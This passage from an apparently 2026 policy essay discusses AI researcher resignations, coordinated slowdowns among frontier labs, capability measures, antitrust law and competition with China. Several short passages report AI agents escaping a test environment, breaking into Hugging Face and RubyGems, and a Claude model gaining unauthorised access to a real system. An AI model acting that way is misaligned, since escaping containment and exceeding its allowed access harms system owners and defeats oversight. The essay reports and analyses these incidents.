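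He had been at Anthropic for four months. Staff must stay for six before they earn any shares, so he left with none, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. How much he gave up isn't public. If his award was $4.5 million over four years, about the average value of unearned awards per Anthropic employee, two more months would have brought him about $560,000, and staying the full four years would have brought him the rest. A pretraining researcher may well have had a larger award.

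Kokotajlo risked more than Coxon in one respect, because he had already earned the shares he stood to lose. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, so he still had a financial interest in one of the two companies he was criticising.

Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines suggest. He feared that Anthropic would compromise safety to beat its competitors, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners", but he told Mills that he had not seen it do so. He also thought that exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify going faster. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates most of his posts into Turkish. In them he says that many people at OpenAI haven't taken the risks to heart, and that people at Anthropic understand the risks but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. He considered this too large a gamble for a private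 company to start by itself.

Coxon was fairly hopeful about agreements between American labs, and thought that incidents such as the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made them more feasible. He thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by asking other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind" (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*).

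Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news. In Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he explains that he had planned to write about his decision at some point and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. He was about to join METR. Benton thought that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but doubted that governments would act while outsiders couldn't see what was happening inside the labs. So he asked for things that outsiders could check:

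- companies should disclose how fast capabilities are improving and how close they are to recursive self-improvement;
- they should follow stricter rules for reporting accidents and near misses;
- their safety frameworks should meet a minimum standard, with independent assessors checking that they do.

### Did Coxon cause Amodei's essay?

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. It is easy to conclude that one led to the other, but a lot had already happened that summer:

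- **4 June:** Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, the first frontier developer to do so explicitly, according to Axios.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.
- **28 July:** Staff published "Pacing the Frontier", with Amodei among the signatories.
- **18 and 31 August:** OpenAI and then Anthropic announced that they had paused some training.
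- **4 September:** The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to pace development together, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.
- **8 September:** Coxon resigned.
- **9 September:** Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real system, as reported by Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*.
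- **11 September:** Benton published his reasons for leaving. Researchers also disclosed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May.
- **12 September:** Amodei published his essay, and Altman and Musk agreed with him.

Amodei had therefore supported the idea of pacing before Coxon resigned. His essay doesn't mention Coxon, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Amodei writes that the speed of progress since mid-year and the attack on Hugging Face finally convinced him. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. People don't always give their real reasons, but these fit the earlier events.

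Coincidence is also plausible. Between 1 June and 12 September, Anthropic or OpenAI made a major statement about pacing or pausing on five of the dates above. A resignation on a random day in that period would have had nearly a one-in-five chance of falling in the four days before one of those statements.

Amodei's only unilateral commitment was to let in embedded evaluators. This is closer to Benton's request than to anything Coxon asked for, but Benton's post appeared only one day earlier. METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, so the company had probably been considering outside assessment for some time.

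Some evidence points the other way. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). After Coxon's posts, AI workers urged top executives to pause, according to six people cited in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* (Isaac and Conger). That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

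Coxon may have prompted Amodei to publish sooner or write more strongly, and certainly gave him a more attentive audience. He is much less likely to have changed Amodei's mind. A dated draft of the essay, or an account from someone who worked on it, would be better evidence if it showed what changed between 8 and 12 September.

Anthropic's later decision to postpone pretraining, Coxon's own field, is closer to what he wanted. But nothing public connects the decision to him.

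### The charge of publicity

Some people think these warnings are advertising. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that sceptics see talk of human extinction as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the possibility of an orchestrated campaign and the theory that Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy before the stock market listing. TheWrap cites critics who think the regulation Amodei wants would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors.

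Coxon's finances are good evidence against the idea that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value for his own benefit. He could have waited two months, earned some shares and resigned just before the listing. His OpenAI shares complicate this a little, but publicly accusing OpenAI of recklessness was unlikely to make them more valuable. Anthropic is also unlikely to have arranged Hubinger's admission that it had no plan, since it was going to ask investors for money a few weeks later.

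The companies can still profit from a sincere warning. Investors bought Anthropic's shares after all this, and some may have taken the staff's fear as a sign of how powerful the technology is. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a stronger criticism of the July letter, writing "They could just stop", as The Next Web reports. This applies much more to Amodei, who can slow his company down, than to an engineer who can't. Amodei would reply that stopping alone lets less careful companies take over, but Anthropic's November delay shows that he could at least do more than sign the letter.

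### How one exit can spread

A resignation can give outsiders new information. This worked best in Kokotajlo's case, because journalists could print the exit agreement and OpenAI couldn't deny it. Coxon, who revealed no hidden document or incident, mostly added testimony that executives and senior researchers were more frightened in private than they sounded in public.

A public resignation can also make it easier for others to speak. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a small cause can have a large effect in this way. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Suppose five worried researchers at a lab would criticise it publicly once 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 other people, respectively, had done so. None of them will go first, so all five stay silent. Then a sixth researcher resigns and speaks out. The first of the five joins her, the second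 joins once there are two critics, and so on until all six have spoken.

In a second hypothetical lab, one number is different, so the thresholds are 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The resignation brings in the first researcher as before, but that makes only two critics, and nobody else will speak until there are three. This lab ends up with two public critics instead of six, even though its staff are almost the same as the first lab's and have the same worries.

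The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. People had hidden their real opinions, so neither the governments nor their opponents knew how close a revolt was. For the same reason, someone who is about to resign can't know whether colleagues will follow, and if they don't, that doesn't prove they disagree.

The reaction to Coxon fits this fairly well. Isaac and Conger describe messages in which one Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," and another wrote that he had said what they had all been saying. Benton published sooner because of him. More than 800 people had already signed the July letter by name, so discussing a slowdown was no longer taboo, but Coxon seems to have made it easier to talk bluntly about extinction. Some people still found it risky to sign even the July letter,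 since 267 of its first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous.

Press attention is the easiest effect to see. According to paddo, Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged, then grew further when the chief executives called for a slowdown. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, though he had already been calling for regulation. President Trump rejected a slowdown the same month.

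A case from finance shows that public attention can change little. On 14 March 2012 Greg Smith, an executive at Goldman Sachs in London, announced his resignation in the *New York Times*. He wrote that the bank put its own profits ahead of its clients and that colleagues called clients "muppets". Goldman's shares fell 3.4% that day, which took more than $2 billion off its market value. Smith's resignation may not account for the whole fall, because the Federal Reserve had published its bank stress test results the evening before.

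Goldman investigated Smith's claims and said it had found no evidence for them. Its profit for 2012 was about two-thirds higher than the year before, and its shares ended the year higher than just before his article appeared. Smith reportedly got $1.5 million for a book, which made it easy for critics to question his motives. He had described Goldman's culture without making a specific demand that the firm could accept or refuse. Goldman had already adopted reforms to its business standards in 2011, and his article doesn't appear to have led to more.

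Finally, a public resignation can discourage recruits. This would hurt a frontier developer more than brief bad publicity, but there is little sign of it so far. OpenAI had about 770 employees when they threatened to leave in 2023, and LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 in July 2026, despite Leike's resignation and others. OpenAI could still have lost the most careful applicants, or a few exceptional researchers who went elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic, and other people who worry about safety may have done the same. If so, resignations may sort staff between labs without reducing the number of people who work on frontier AI.

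### Which demands succeed

Staff have mostly won specific demands that were easy for companies to grant. OpenAI could drop a contract clause with one message to former employees, and Google could do without a small contract. A demand for a fifth of OpenAI's chips was just as specific, but meeting it would have weakened the company's position in the race, and staff didn't get the chips. The 2023 revolt is only a partial exception, because bringing Altman back hurt the directors but helped the company's business.

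Concessions that cost a company little can also be temporary. Google had hardly any military AI business to lose when it made its weapons pledge in 2018, and it dropped the pledge when that market looked more important. OpenAI's change to its exit agreements is harder to reverse, because the company can't easily silence former employees who have already kept their shares and criticised it.

This suggests that AI staff acting alone could win demands that are easy for their employers to meet and for outsiders to check. They could ask for a public record of when each large training run starts, or for evaluators to see the logs that show whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait. They are less likely to win a long training pause, because a lab that paused could lose its place among the leaders, and no staff campaign has yet won a concession that large. The July signatories seem to have understood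 this, since they asked for a way to slow every company down at once.

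## How rivals could slow down together

An agreement to slow every company down at once would need to set a measurable limit, provide a way to check compliance, penalize violations, and include every serious competitor. The 2026 proposals differ mainly in which of these they leave out.

### Promises that start when enough rivals sign

An assurance contract takes effect only once enough people have joined. In crowdfunding, for example, backers pay only if the project reaches its target, so they lose no money if it falls short.

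In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each company gets 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both race. Suppose A and B can sign a contract to go slowly, with a heavy penalty for cheating, that takes effect only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, because a refusal voids the contract and both then race. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. Signing can therefore only help A, even though a bare promise is worthless in this game, as long as somebody can catch cheating and collect the penalty.

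In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause AI development, so that the option would exist. Tech Trenches interpreted this as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did. A single refusal would keep such a pledge from taking effect. Even if five companies each had an independent 90% chance of signing, all five would sign only 59% of the time.

A contract that needs only four of the five companies would take effect 92% of the time. But in about a third of all cases, one company would stay outside and race against four slow rivals, and each company would like to be the one outside. Anthropic's call couldn't bring about a pause by itself, but it still had some value because the means of checking a pause take time to build.

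*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, describes four ways for developers to pause together after a model fails a safety test. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or hire a shared auditor and pause if any model fails. The fourth option is a law requiring them to test and pause, which is the only one that covers a company that refuses to take part.

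### Looking for a number

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit because inspectors can count chips, but developers keep learning to do more with less of it. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's 2025 safety law uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, so a limit based on it could miss most of those models.

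OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Perplexity is the same measure with the logarithm undone, in this case 8. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

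Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses he admits, including that companies test on different data and that perplexity doesn't capture anything a model learns after pretraining.

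Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own loss curve. His scores for OpenAI's older models, which come from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index, show how much the second weakness matters.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
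| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage that both companies blamed for some of their agents' misbehaviour. Kaplan would rather combine capability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a waiting period. That combination is harder to cheat, but someone has to decide how much each result counts, and companies will dispute those decisions.

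Pachocki's measure may still be better than a compute cap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes someone at METR who prefers it because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. OpenAI also revealed something useful to its competitors, and Anthropic did the same 12 days later, which is a small example of the reciprocity that a stag hunt requires. But a company gives up far less by publishing a curve than by delaying a model.

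### What the 2026 proposals would require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the least demanding option. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. None of these measures limits how fast a company can develop AI.

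Amodei's September plan, outlined at the start, asks companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. In November he added five principles for an American law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail. They would apply only to frontier companies:

1. A developer would assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
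2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build the next one for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
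5. Regulators could stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match.

In 2026, Anthropic sped up to a new model about every 40 days. At that rate, a 90-day wait would always keep at least the two newest models out of capability research, a much tighter limit than Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The last principle could be stricter still, but Amodei gives no values for its thresholds and leaves them to an agency such as CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

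Amodei had asked for less in June, when his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing before release. Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a threshold of computing power | Frontier models, with capability thresholds for the fifth principle |
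| What regulators could block | Release | Release, training and internal use |
| Speed limit | None among the listed measures | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
| State laws | Congress could override them only with rules at least as strict | States could go further in most areas |

Amodei's public position therefore became stricter on every row of the table within five months. The bill Anthropic's lobbyists are prepared to support will be a better test of that position than either essay. OpenAI also published a plan in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) found that the plan explained how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure danger or choose assessors.

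Zvi worries that companies could satisfy rules on assessments and testing without changing much. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law but follows a separate policy in practice. A waiting period is harder to comply with in name only, since an evaluator can check it by comparing two dates in a log.

On the day Amodei published his November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz. Developers would still be rewarded for reaching a limit first, though not for exceeding it. The limits would also require a way to measure intelligence above the human level, and the closest thing OpenAI has offered is Pachocki's loss curve.

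In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an international research project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, along with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A single joint project would end the race between developers, whereas standards and inspections would keep them in check while they compete.

The AI Futures Project goes further than the American companies. Its first option, the temporary pause described at the start, is a stopgap until one of these is ready:

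- Developers would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. They would publish the safety work, so that anyone who hid capability research in it would be giving the results to competitors.
- Developers could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get most models before the company's own researchers did.
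- Outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The group would choose either of the first two and move to the risk limit later. That limit is less strict than it sounds, because three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a 42% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold enormously high, but thinks even this might be difficult to achieve. It also warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use their subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power would treat all the companies alike.

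### When a joint delay breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn price fixing automatically but judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits and harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available. It could also look like an agreement to restrict output, a standard example of what the Act forbids.

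A company that delays a model by itself has made no agreement, so Anthropic's November delay raises no antitrust problem. It is less clear whether an offer to slow down if others do would raise one. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to collude, partly because of what its chief executive had said about prices on a public call with investors. Officials are much less likely to treat an essay about safety that way, but a cautious lawyer would consider the risk.

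Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. There is reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals, since in 1969 the Justice Department settled a case in which it had accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution.

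The existing antitrust exceptions help companies share information much more than they help them stop work. A law on joint research guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason and can reduce damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Companies may also lobby together for a law, and if Congress then orders all of them to wait, they are obeying the law rather than making a private agreement.

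Companies have had less guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who has since become the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal, so Felstead sees some hope of new guidelines. In the meantime, AI companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view. Felstead also suggests that Congress could allow restrictions on output that are temporary, open to review and tied to a particular danger. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

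### The cartel objection

A delay that every leading lab joined could be profitable, which gives critics of a slowdown a stronger argument than the accusation of hype. Anthropic spent roughly $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If all the leading labs agreed to halve that work, Anthropic could sell about $3 billion of computing to customers every six months without falling behind its rivals. Those customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the old ones, much as they would under a cartel in any other industry.

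New companies could suffer too. In a post quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argued that regulating labs with large legal teams lets those incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would oversee the officials with the power to switch off a model. According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

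A law that required developers to monitor their models after release and be able to withdraw them might hurt open models the most. Developers of open models publish the weights so that anyone can run or change them, and nobody can monitor or withdraw a model after that. The law would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights above the threshold. Users would lose a cheap alternative to the big companies, and independent researchers would lose models they can study in full.

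Supporters of Amodei's law can reply that it covers only frontier companies. A startup below the threshold could continue at full speed while the leaders waited, which should help it catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to hold companies liable even when they have followed the rules. A company seeking protection from competition and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either. Anthropic also partly met Sacks's challenge in November, though only with a six-week delay.

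These replies work fairly well for a waiting period that a public agency sets and enforces, but they don't work for a private pact, in which the companies would choose their own limit and could use it to protect their profits. Open models remain a problem in both cases. A startup would also lose its advantage once it reached the threshold, so the law would help it approach the leaders but not overtake them. The best safeguard is probably to give the rule an end date, so that Congress has to look at who gained before renewing it.

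### What if China keeps going?

If American developers slowed down alone, an authoritarian government could end up with the most powerful AI, and the Americans might be unable to recover the lead. They might also gain very little safety, because a careless Chinese developer could cause the catastrophe they had hoped to prevent only a few months later. A treaty that China could secretly break would be worse than no treaty if the United States kept to it.

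The US government has accepted at least part of this argument. Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. After his summit with Xi Jinping that month, the US and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Beijing's statement called it simply an AI dialogue, The Express Tribune reported. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits how fast either country develops AI. Berkowitz saw no sign that people in China were having the same doubts as the American companies.

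How far American AI developers can slow down without losing their lead depends on the size of that lead and on how much of Chinese developers' speed comes from following them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow. Following lets them train on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that others have already shown to work.

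If American companies held back each release by six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. But ChinaTalk notes that such delays don't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow that growth, but the American companies would lose part of their lead. If a developer's training compute normally grows fourfold a year, halving that compute would set the developer back six months of growth. That would erase nearly the whole lead if Chinese developers continued at the same speed.

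ChinaTalk doesn't expect Chinese developers to overtake American ones that slow down, because they would have fewer American advances to follow and are short of chips. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument and adds that there would be less for them to steal. The argument is good, but it relies on an estimate of how Chinese developers would do without an American leader, which nobody has observed. Amodei would therefore keep export controls on chips and limit China's remote access to data centres while seeking an agreement.

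An agreement to slow down would need inspectors. They could probably count the largest data centres, which use enormous amounts of electricity, and trace advanced chips, since few factories make them. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes that CAISI and the industry form a consortium to develop tools for this. The consortium would have hardware to test the tools on and a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Even good tools might miss stolen weights or a better training method. The low computing figures for Claude make the problem worse, because a smaller training run is easier to hide.

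### Making the prize smaller

Rivals would have less reason to race if the winner had to share the profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away a large part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. Their main aim was to spread the benefits of AI, but such a promise could also make winning less valuable.

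Who receives the money turns out to matter. Suppose two equal companies compete for a prize of $1,000 billion. By going a month faster, one of them can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%, but it adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. (The numbers are invented.)

| What happens to the prize | Gain from better odds | Loss from extra danger | Best choice |
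|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps it all | $25 billion | $15 billion | Hurry |
| The winner gives half to the public | $12.5 billion | $7.5 billion | Hurry |
| The companies split half equally and the winner keeps the rest | $12.5 billion | $15 billion | Wait |

Hurrying gains the company 2.5% of the difference between winning and losing. The extra danger costs it 3% of what it can expect on average, which is $500 billion in the first and third rows and $250 billion in the second. Giving half to the public reduces both the gain from hurrying and the loss from a disaster, so the company's choice stays the same. If each company also had an existing business worth $200 billion, the extra danger would cost it another $6 billion. It would then wait in the second row as well as the third, but still hurry in the first.

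Sharing with rivals works better in this example but runs into antitrust law. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had pooled their profits. Congress exempted some newspaper agreements the next year, so it could do the same for AI, though it would first have to answer the objection that such agreements create cartels. In its charter, OpenAI similarly promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. Felstead thinks that keeping this promise could break the law, and that the promise is too vague to matter much yet.

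Companies would have found a windfall clause easier to accept when the windfall was remote. OpenAI used to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, but it dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring. Anthropic's new shareholders paid for a claim on all its profits. Even with a windfall clause, a founder who mainly wants to decide how the development of powerful AI turns out would still want to win.

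### Which proposals change the race

| Proposal | Does it limit speed? | What it does to the incentive to race |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Nothing directly, because it only adds checks |
| Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators | Not by themselves | Little directly, but they can show each company whether its rivals are keeping a promise |
| Power to block unsafe models | When regulators use it | Makes cutting safety less rewarding, but not being first |
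| Legal wait, or a minimum age for models used in research | Yes | Reduces how much a new model speeds up the next one |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | Yes | Leaves less to race with |
| Agreed limit on capability | At the limit | Removes the reward for going past it, but companies can still race to reach it |
| Profit sharing between rivals | No | Makes winning less valuable |

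The checks in the second row might be enough in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The legal wait looks like the easiest to write and enforce of the measures that change the incentive, because Congress wouldn't have to define intelligence or divide anyone's profits. Its weakness is the phrase "much more capable", since a developer could improve its models in steps that are each too small to trigger the wait. The AI Futures Project's version avoids this problem by starting the wait when each model's training ends, however small the improvement.
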